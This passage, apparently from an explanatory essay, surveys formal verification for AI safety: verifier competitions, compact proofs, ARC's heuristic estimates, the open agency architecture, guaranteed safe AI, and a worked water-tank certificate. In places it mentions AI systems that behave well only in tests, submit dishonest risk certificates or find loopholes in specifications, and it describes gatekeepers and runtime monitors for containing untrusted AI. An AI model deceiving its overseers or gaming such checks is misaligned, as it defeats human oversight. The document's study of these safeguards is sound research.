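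The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limits were often under two minutes, including for the ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

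The 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use, because the entrants proposed many of the problems themselves and voted on which to include in the main track. The organisers entered a deliberately simple verifier, which settled 1,551 problems. Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One network trained for provable robustness labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66.0% of them that the correct label survived changes of 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

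A proof is only reliable if the verifier that produced it is correct, and verifiers have bugs. In one competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and even the winner did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, so an answer close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a claim that none exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof certificate for those claims.

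### Two obstacles to proving a language model harmless

The first obstacle is size. Developers rarely publish the size of their best language models, but Paul Christiano mentions models with trillions of parameters in *returning to arc*. A model with one trillion parameters has about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers, which are a closer comparison because language models are transformers too. Those vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

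Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because of *attention*, the operation that sets how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies together quantities that vary with the input and passes them through an exponential function. Researchers were still working on bounds for this operation in 2026, in papers such as *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

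The number of possible inputs adds to the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, need a number of trials proportional to that total. Proofs about language models therefore need a set of inputs with enough structure for a verifier to treat many of them together. The same paper explains that limiting how fast a model's output can change is a poor substitute, because such limits apply to distances between numerical vectors rather than differences between texts, and they become looser with each layer.

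The other obstacle, which no increase in verifier speed would remove, is that nobody has formally defined "harmless" in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. Instructions for disabling a smoke alarm can help an electrician or an arsonist. Whether they do harm depends on who reads them and what happens next, and neither is part of the output. Local robustness avoids this difficulty by requiring only that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly, whether or not the answer is right. That is rarely what matters for a chatbot, since changing one word of a request can properly change the answer.

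The sentence classifier in the competition shows how much a specification can leave out. Its designers wanted to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is a robot, or asks a medical question. They generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. A verifier can prove that the small classifier is right everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase they did not generate may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

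Some researchers wanted to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used seL4 and HACMS as models and suggested combining guarantees about separate components. This approach suits a system built from parts with distinct jobs better than one large network. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out an agenda for verifying that a system and its environment together satisfy a property. An engineer may be unable to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but can require that a car never hit one, given a mathematical model of the road. This makes the specification much easier to write, but the proof also depends on the model of the environment. The 2024 proposals for guaranteed safe AI have the same structure.

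### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

CROWN-type verifiers treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers knew how a network reached its answers, they might be able to shorten the proof. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a trained network's internal workings to find the algorithm it follows. Gross and colleagues (2024) combined mechanistic interpretability with formal proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

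"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) studied very small transformers, with one layer of attention and little else, that had learned to pick the largest number from a list. The aim was to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible lists right. One way is to try every list, but there are 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers below 64. If the network works by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can instead check how strongly the network prefers each number to each smaller one, and whether it copies each number correctly. There are only about 2,000 such pairs, however long the list.

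*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound on its performance. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Gross and colleagues found that understanding more about a network let them write shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The tightness of the bound therefore gives interpretability researchers a way to grade explanations, which they otherwise largely lack.

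The main obstacle to basing proofs on explanations of a network was a problem called compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the leftover errors add up. If 1,000 leftover terms can each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction, the proof must allow for a shift of 10. If the terms were independent, the typical shift would be about 0.3. In a larger network, the allowance can easily exceed the quantity that the proof is meant to bound.

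Compact proofs remain mainly a way to test explanations of small models. Gross and colleagues left larger networks and more complicated tasks to future work, and could not shorten one substantial part of the proof even for their own networks. Others have continued to combine the two fields, as in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which aims to extend findings about a single input to every input in a bounded neighbourhood. Gross and colleagues suggested, as one remedy for the accumulated errors, replacing the worst case with a typical case, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does.

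### Estimates in place of proofs

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. At one point ARC described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its central idea is the *heuristic argument*, which estimates a quantity by reasoning about its structure, without proving the estimate correct. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed the basic rule of treating two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are connected. A heuristic estimate, unlike a valid proof, can therefore be overturned by a new argument.

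The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10^18. Measuring that by testing would take about 10^18 trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. This approach has the same weakness as the lift's two sensors. If a common cause produces all three conditions, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

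ARC also wants to avoid sampling because of the danger that Yudkowsky and colleagues had raised, a system that behaves well only in tests. It looks for *mechanistic* estimates, which never assume that a system will behave on new inputs as it did on old ones, although it admits that it has no formal definition of the word. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as testing. In the first version, for every network M there is an explanation π, not much longer than the network itself, with which an estimator G satisfies:

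(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² · Var[M]

E[M] is the network's true average output, and Var[M] measures how much the output varies between inputs. The estimator may take only about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, so the inequality requires it to match the accuracy of testing in about the same time. The principle is trivial as stated, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore revised it to require accurate estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network. People need not understand π, which may be as large and obscure as the network.

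ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case, plain layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Its algorithm estimates the average output without running any inputs through the network. It starts from the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. When it needs more accuracy, it also tracks more complicated relationships between nodes. For a fixed number of layers with n nodes each, the paper proves that sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was greater when estimating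 the probabilities of rarer events.

This is an advance over sampling, but it is far from a safety guarantee. The networks had about 330,000 weights and were untrained, so they had learned nothing that an explanation would need to describe. The theorem also bounds the average error over random networks, so it does not certify any particular network. ARC chose this simple setting deliberately. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team moved to random networks after earlier work in which methods that use a model's internals had already beaten simple sampling.

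The main difficulty is finding structure in trained networks and using it to improve estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says the team does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of this. Finding structure in a finished network may be impossible in the worst case, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. Work on another early goal, detecting when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has stated the goal mathematically.

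Christiano has returned to lead ARC and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant. He considers it very likely that neural networks have explanations of the kind ARC wants, but less than 50% likely that anyone can find them with reasonable resources. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance this will be clear within six to twelve months. Even if it succeeds, ARC will need a mathematical function that scores a model's behaviour as good or bad. The "Mike's-Eye View" calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well.

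## Why the idea came back, 2020 to 2024

By 2020 MIRI had given up its main research programme, and academics could verify only networks far smaller than the most capable ones. Over the next four years, a few researchers nevertheless revived the hope of proving that very capable AI systems are safe. They wanted AI systems to write the proofs and a small, trusted program to check them.

### Machines that write proofs

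*A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) was mainly about mathematics, not safety. It proposed *autoformalisation*, in which an AI system reads ordinary mathematical writing and turns it into statements and proofs that a computer can check. People do this very slowly. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

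In a 2019 draft, Szegedy considered a system with a translator and a theorem prover. The translator produces several formal versions of a sentence, and the prover tries to prove or refute each one. If it proves a version that isn't trivial, the translation is probably right, and the system can learn from it. If this test is too weak, mistranslations get through and the system trains itself to make more of them. Szegedy did not think a system could learn to write programs from plain-language descriptions this way, because it would have no way to detect when a program didn't match the description. But he hoped that a system trained on mathematics could later turn such a description into a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

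Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade. The newsletter essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* questioned whether there is a single human level to reach. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal language. By 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so Szegedy's forecast was not too bold, at least for mathematics.

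This progress weakened the main practical objection to formal verification, which was that it took too much work. If machines could find proofs easily, engineers could verify far more than small programs such as the seL4 kernel, and a proof checker would catch any mistakes in the proofs. However, the new proposals also needed machines to help describe the world, and no program can check such a description the way a proof checker checks a proof.

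### The open agency architecture

David Dalrymple, a researcher then at Oxford who writes online as "davidad", published the first full plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. He proposed building an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic one. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler argued that an organisation with separate roles for planning, deciding, acting and auditing handles large tasks, such as building a factory, better than a single opaque process does.

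Dalrymple's plan has four main stages.

1. AI systems draft a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world from scientific knowledge, and people review each addition, much as programmers review changes to code. Other AI systems help people state, in the language of the model, what must not happen.
2. Developers train an AI system inside the model and use a model checker to prove limits on how likely it is to break those rules.
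3. Representatives of the people affected bargain over the candidate systems and decide whether to deploy one.
4. The chosen system acts mostly by delegating to narrower systems with short time limits.

The world model had to allow for ignorance as well as chance. Dalrymple therefore wanted a set of probability distributions instead of one, and to require that the system be safe under all of them. He noted that such sets also appear in a 2013 result by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others on agents that reason about their own probabilities, so some of MIRI's mathematics carried over into the new plan.

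To make the plan easier to picture, Kolly and Segerie compared its world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). They reported that building the model would involve reviewing about two million scientific papers. Dalrymple expected this to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He also thought a fairly short list of limits would be enough for safety. For example, a person who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

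Dalrymple believed that if any of his assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is reasonable for the proofs, since a missing proof is obvious. It is less convincing for the world model, because a proof can be valid even if the model contains an error nobody noticed. One commenter added that an AI system that could find a plan satisfying the theorem could also find the theorem's loopholes.

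### Proofs checked by hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed building safety checks into machines. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro had argued for provable safety ten years earlier. Their proposal relied on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula had introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running it.

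In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful computer chips run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and that other dangerous equipment make similar checks. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. They compared the system to the approval of new medicines in the United States, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

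Tegmark and Omohundro expected the approved programs to be ordinary code, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. AI systems would write this code, or researchers would use interpretability tools to extract a network's algorithm and turn it into code. They admitted that an AI system might need to be at least as capable as a person to explain its own skills in code, by which time it could be too late.

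Advocates of formal guarantees were optimistic about the proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection, and by 2022 a Meta system had reached 82.6%. A checker for such proofs took only 300 lines of Python.

The paper's subtitle describes this approach as "the only path to controllable AGI". Part of the argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI system might find out how. The first step is correct for a fixed, finite machine, since one could in principle check every state. But the proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so people could have a safe machine and be unable to prove it. The argument also does not cover physical effects missing from the mathematical description of the machine. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting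 the physical properties of their hardware.

### A government agency takes up the plan

ARIA had meanwhile made Dalrymple a programme director. In late 2023, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the case for public funding. Dalrymple wrote that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods, and that much of the promising work had become feasible "only this year" because of new language models. To show the limits of testing, he described how a strong amateur had beaten a superhuman Go program by surrounding a ring of its stones, a threat that the program failed to recognise.

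In early 2024 ARIA published Dalrymple's first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme. Its centrepiece was the *gatekeeper*, an AI-assisted system that would let another AI system operate only within limits people had agreed for a particular use. Dalrymple organised the work around three objections:

- Nobody can state formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He wanted software with which experts in fields such as power grids could write such statements.
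- An AI system that met the specification would be too weak to compete. He wanted a simulated controller that came with a proof and still outperformed controllers without one.
- Nobody would use the result. He wanted at least one organisation to put such a system into service.

By its end, the programme was meant to demonstrate an improvement on existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

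The programme had £59 million of public money, which ARIA could use to fund mathematicians and companies. MIRI, by contrast, had depended mostly on private donors and a single large foundation, and had struggled to interest academics. The timing also helped, because the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention to AI, and Dalrymple planned to coordinate with it.

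### Why rivals were supposed to agree

Dalrymple's most ambitious aim was an agreement among the world's leading AI powers to run the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They would use these systems to build defences against "rogue" AI, and could then lift the restriction. He thought the agreement could hold if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and AI still delivered more than 5% of its potential economic value during that time.

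He supported this with a simple game between two players, each of which chooses safe or unrestricted AI. A player gets 1 for winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident, and 0 if there is an accident. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of an accident with unrestricted AI and 0.6% with safe AI. If the restricted period lasts ten years and AI delivers about 17% of its potential value during that time, one player's expected payoffs are:

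| | Other player chooses safe AI | Other player chooses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safe AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chooses unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. Choosing safe AI yields 0.66 rather than 0.51 if the other player also chooses it, and choosing unrestricted AI yields 0.28 rather than 0.08 if the other does the same. An agreement would therefore be stable once both sides trusted it, but a race would be stable too. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe AI only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do so. Dalrymple wanted the checking software to be public, partly so that rivals could verify each other's certificates.

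The result also depends heavily on the 50% risk of an accident. Dalrymple chose this figure because it expresses the least confidence either way; he did not estimate it from evidence. By his formulas, each player does better by breaking the agreement if the risk is below about 34%. A government that considered the danger real but modest would have a reason to defect, however well the gatekeeper worked. The plan could therefore work only if the technology succeeded and governments became much more worried about AI.

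### Doubts about the timetable

The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published in 2023 called for AI laboratories to commit to the plan by 2028 and for an international consortium by 2029. The plan depended on AI systems almost as capable as people, since only these could write the world model. But the major laboratories would then have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Kolly and Segerie warned that the plan could quickly fail if general AI arrived early or one major laboratory refused.

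Other forecasts made the schedule look even tighter. Tegmark and Omohundro cited median predictions of 2027 and 2032 for the arrival of AGI, depending on its definition. Even the hopeful case in Dalrymple's game, ten years of restricted AI, would have lasted until about 2034. The technical plan could meet its schedule only if the political agreement delayed the most dangerous systems.

Another reader doubted that anyone could use the approach to run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed a minimal test of its usefulness. This reader wanted small prototypes that addressed the hardest questions early, and expected them to fail. About two years later, one of the two people who had explained the plan reviewed it and still admired it, but wrote that it was "probably not going to happen in time". Nobody seemed to have built even the roadmap's toy version, which was based on the video game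 Super Mario and meant to show how the mathematics would work. These criticisms were fair, because a small demonstration would have tested the idea long before the full world model existed.

### Seventeen authors and a common name

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) gave the approach a common name. It defined a *guaranteed safe AI* system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

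"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" had 17 authors, who gave the idea an academic standing that MIRI had never had. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and senior computer scientists at Columbia, Cornell and Stanford. Szegedy, Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed, as did Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, who had spent years on the verification of learning systems. The revival consisted partly of bringing separate projects together. Szegedy wrote his 2020 paper to advance automated reasoning, but it later became a "central example" of guaranteed safe AI.

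The new name covered guarantees of very different strengths. The strongest was a proof that a system never breaks its specification within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also accepted an estimate of the risk that converges on the correct value only as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate can be useful, but it may still be wrong after any finite amount of computing, so "guarantee" is a loose term for it.

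### From "provably Friendly" to "quantitative guarantees"

Supporters also began to describe the idea differently.

| | Up to 2013 | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What they wanted to prove | Yudkowsky: "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" | Dalrymple and colleagues: "quantitative safety guarantees" |
| Why they wanted proof | MIRI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." | Tegmark and Omohundro: "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" |
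| What they compared it to | Yudkowsky: computer chips that nobody can patch after sale | ARIA: "nuclear power and passenger aviation" |
| What would count as success | Yudkowsky: an AI system whose benevolent motivations last | Dalrymple: an AI system whose risk stays below an agreed level in a given use |

The language became more modest mainly at ARIA. Tegmark and Omohundro's claims in 2023 were as absolute as MIRI's had been ten years earlier. The comparison with other industries was not entirely new either, since Kornai had made it in 2012. But officials already knew how to regulate reactors and aircraft, while "Friendly AI" had required listeners to accept an unfamiliar theory about machine minds. A numerical limit on risk also gives regulators something to negotiate and enforce.

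The comparison is somewhat misleading about how those industries became safe. Aviation relies mostly on tests, backup systems and the investigation of past accidents. Proof plays a small part, and nobody has proved that an airliner will not crash. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood them better. These figures come from counting real bridges. A new kind of AI system would have no such record, and its calculated risk would be only as reliable as the world model behind it.

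ARIA softened its wording within the year. A later revision of the first thesis changed the subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design" and widened the programme to include the weaker kind of estimate.

### A proof about effects instead of motives

Yudkowsky and colleagues had wanted to prove what an AI system was trying to do. The biggest change was that the new proposals called for proofs about the system's effects instead, so its motives no longer mattered. The checker rejects a false proof even if a deceptive AI system wrote it, and a valid proof shows that the harm cannot happen within the model of the world used in the proof.

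Tegmark and Omohundro let AI systems write the code and the proofs "but not the proof-checker". Each new version has to pass the same check as the last, which avoids MIRI's problem of how an agent can trust its successor. In this respect the plans of 2022 to 2024 are much closer to Gordon's planetary rovers of 2000, whose model checker also stayed fixed, than to the Gödel machine.

The specification could also be less ambitious. Yudkowsky had proposed that AI should eventually pursue *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Dalrymple explicitly left the deeper question of values for later and wanted only to rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic standard of living.

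In return, the new approach needs a reliable model of everything the system might affect. A proof about what a program is trying to do can stop at the edge of a chip, but a proof about its effects may have to cover power stations, diseases and people. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly errors in such a model could add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability of at least:

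(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over many steps, this probability falls towards zero. Yudkowsky had turned to proof to avoid multiplying probabilities in this way, but a proof that depends on a world model has the same problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on testing alone. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But even if a machine could have such a model, people might not be able to read it and confirm that it is right.

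## How a world model, a specification and a verifier work together

Suppose an AI system has designed a controller for a water tank. The controller opens and closes a drain while water flows in at an unpredictable rate, and an overflow would flood the building. Nobody can tell from the controller's code whether it is safe. Under the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, somebody must supply three things before anyone switches it on:

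- a world model of how the water level responds to the inflow and the drain
- a specification, such as "the chance that the tank ever overflows is at most 1 in 1,000"
- a verifier to establish that the controller meets the specification in that model

In mathematical terms, the controller is a *policy* π, a rule that chooses an action from everything the system has observed so far. The world model m takes the state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states and observations with their probabilities or, as in Dalrymple's 2022 plan, with a whole set of possible probabilities. The specification φ gives each policy and model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates that score, or a range that contains it, and the policy passes if the result is within agreed limits. If φ is the probability that the tank never overflows, the requirement is:

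φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999

The AI system that designed the controller can be huge and untrustworthy, because the proof covers only the controller. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compared using such a system to handling uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-built containment vessel.

The world model must also cover every effect of the system that matters to the specification and, if possible, overestimate the danger. The most disputed question about the framework is whether anyone can build such a model outside narrow engineering problems.

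### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are the levels for the world model:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known scientific models |
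| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since engineers usually fit them to measurements rather than derive them from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate model by hand for a system that deals with the economy or the general public. They suggest that language models could write it as a readable program, which would reach level 2 or 3, or perhaps 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

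One way to include people in a world model is to list everything they might do, without saying how likely each action is. A model for a self-driving car could let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to running speed, and the car would have to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting human behaviour, but such a car may hardly move in a crowded street.

The levels for the specification run from having none to a complete account of human wishes:

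| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to define |
| 4 | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people audit |
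| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want, in every situation |

Level 3 is routine in control engineering, where a rule might require a drone to stay inside a given region. AI companies that train chatbots to follow written principles are at about level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues also list some useful rules that seem fairly easy to state, such as that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain pathogens, or that a computer must never admit a user without the right credentials. In the interview, Dalrymple gave the example of an automated factory that can make only protective masks. Defining "makes only masks" is easier than defining which genetic sequences are harmless.

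Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification, unlike a goal that an AI system maximises, be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to go further. Even so, a rule that stands in for "harm" may work in ordinary conditions and fail when a capable planner searches for ways around it. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. For a power-grid controller, blackouts that would have happened anyway would then not count towards the limit.

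The verifier has the most levels, because the list includes ordinary testing:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | An automated search for failures, guided by the system's outputs |
| 5 | The same search, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
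| 7 | The same sampling, beginning where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same sampling, with a known limit on what it has missed after a finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees begin at level 8 on their scale. Developers test chatbots with methods from the first five levels. The computer-checked proof of the seL4 kernel is at level 9, because it is too long for most people to read. Level 10 is unnecessary for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the checker. No verifier can yet prove much about a large neural network directly, so the practical approach is to have the large network design something smaller.

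An overall guarantee is only as good as its weakest component, so a level 9 proof cannot make up for a level 1 simulator.

### Installing a controller that nobody trusts

For the tank, the process could go as follows.

1. People audit the world model. It states that, with the proposed kind of controller, the level rises by 1 centimetre each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 centimetre with probability 2/3. The level starts at 0, meaning its normal height, and the tank overflows at 10.
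2. An AI system, working inside a sealed computer, produces a controller and a certificate.
3. A small trusted checker tests the certificate against the model and the specification. If the certificate fails, the checker rejects the controller and can report where the problem lies.
4. If the certificate passes, engineers install the controller together with a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions.
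5. If the readings stop fitting the model, the monitor hands control to a backup controller that relies on fewer assumptions. For the tank, it might simply open a second drain.
6. After a fixed period, the controller has to pass the check again, or the backup takes over.

Most of the work is in agreeing on a model and a specification. Once people have done that, checking another controller against them takes little extra work, whereas a new AI system normally needs a new round of tests.

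### A certificate that takes one line to check

The certificate for the tank is a danger score that doubles with every centimetre:

V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

Here x is the water level. The score is 1/1024 at the normal level and 1 at the point of overflow. The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 whenever the tank overflows, and that its average does not rise from one minute to the next. The first two are obvious from the formula, and the third takes one line:

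⅓ · V(x + 1) + ⅔ · V(x − 1) = ⅓ · 2V(x) + ⅔ · ½V(x) = V(x)

This limits the risk because the average of V over all possible histories of the tank stays at its starting value of 1/1024, if each history stops when the level reaches 10. V is 1 in every history that ends in an overflow and at least 0 in all others, so if the probability of an overflow were more than 1/1024, the average would be too. This is true after any number of minutes, so the chance that the tank *ever* overflows is at most 1/1024, which meets the limit of 1 in 1,000.

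A dishonest AI system gains nothing by understating the risk. Suppose it submitted V(x) = 3^(x − 10), which would put the risk at only 1 in 59,049. The checker would compute the average next score as ⅓ · 3V(x) + ⅔ · ⅓V(x), or 11/9 of the present score, and reject the certificate because the average next score must never exceed the present one. Mathematicians call a quantity that meets this condition a *supermartingale*.

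The model is flawed because it lets the level fall forever. Suppose instead that the tank is empty at 0, so the level stays there whenever it would have fallen further. The average next score at 0 is then ⅓ · 2V(0) + ⅔ · V(0), or 4/3 of V(0), and the original certificate fails. The checker is right to reject it, because the level keeps returning to 0 and can climb again each time, so the tank is certain to overflow eventually.

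A time limit makes a guarantee possible again. Each minute adds at most a third of V(0) to the average score, so the risk of overflow within one hour is at most (1 + 60/3)/1024, or about 2%. If engineers raise the overflow point from 10 to 20, the risk over a whole day falls below 1 in 2,000. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend approving systems for limited periods partly because shorter periods make verification easier.

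The same reasoning can help design the monitor. In the original model, the chance that the level ever reaches 5 is at most 1/32, so a monitor that hands control to the backup at 5 will rarely raise a false alarm. If the drain partly jams and the level starts rising two minutes out of three, it will climb about 1 centimetre every three minutes, which gives the backup about 15 minutes to act before the tank overflows. A monitor is useful only if it leaves enough time for the backup to act. It also cannot detect a fault that leaves the sensor readings looking normal.

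Some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, cannot safely switch off their controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the car's backup controller its own, smaller specification, such as stopping safely, and a world model with fewer assumptions about the road.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

The tank has a single changing number, and a person can find V with a little algebra. A power grid has thousands, and nobody could guess a formula for its V. A *neural certificate* is a neural network that serves the same purpose as V. A typical method for producing one has four steps.

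1. A program picks many states of the system and trains the network to satisfy the certificate's conditions in all of them.
2. A verifier searches for a violation anywhere in the permitted range, including states that the training never used.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains the network again.
4. If it proves that there are none, the network is a valid certificate.

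Poor training wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee, because the second step covers every state in the model. Ammann describes this as giving the hard search to AI while the checker "stays small and trusted".

Engineers use several kinds of certificate. A *Lyapunov function* keeps decreasing until the system settles, like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. A *barrier function* draws a line between the starting states and the dangerous ones, and shows that the system never crosses it. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* gives a lower limit on the probability that the system reaches its target without first entering a dangerous state. Of the three, this is the closest to the tank's certificate.

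Checking a learned certificate can take a very long time, even when the checking program is small. If the states form a continuous range, the verifier usually divides the range into small boxes and bounds the network's output in each, much as in the interval method for neural networks. With 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million boxes and ten variables give 10^20. Smarter methods need fewer boxes, but the number of variables still limits what anyone can verify.

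### World models that prove limits on what can happen

The purpose of a world model is to support proofs about limits, for example that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. It does not have to forecast what will happen. Dalrymple said in the interview that a world model is "not a simulator", in response to the common objection that nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, let alone the whole world. The tank's certificate likewise gives no forecast of the water level at any time.

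He described two ways of establishing such limits without following every event. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part of a system has a guarantee that holds as long as the parts connected to it meet theirs. The operators of a reservoir might prove that it never releases more than a certain flow, and the designers of a tank downstream might prove that it never overflows at that flow. Anyone can combine the two proofs without simulating the reservoir and the tank together. The other method uses physical quantities such as energy. If a machine holds only a certain amount of energy, no sequence of events inside it can release more.

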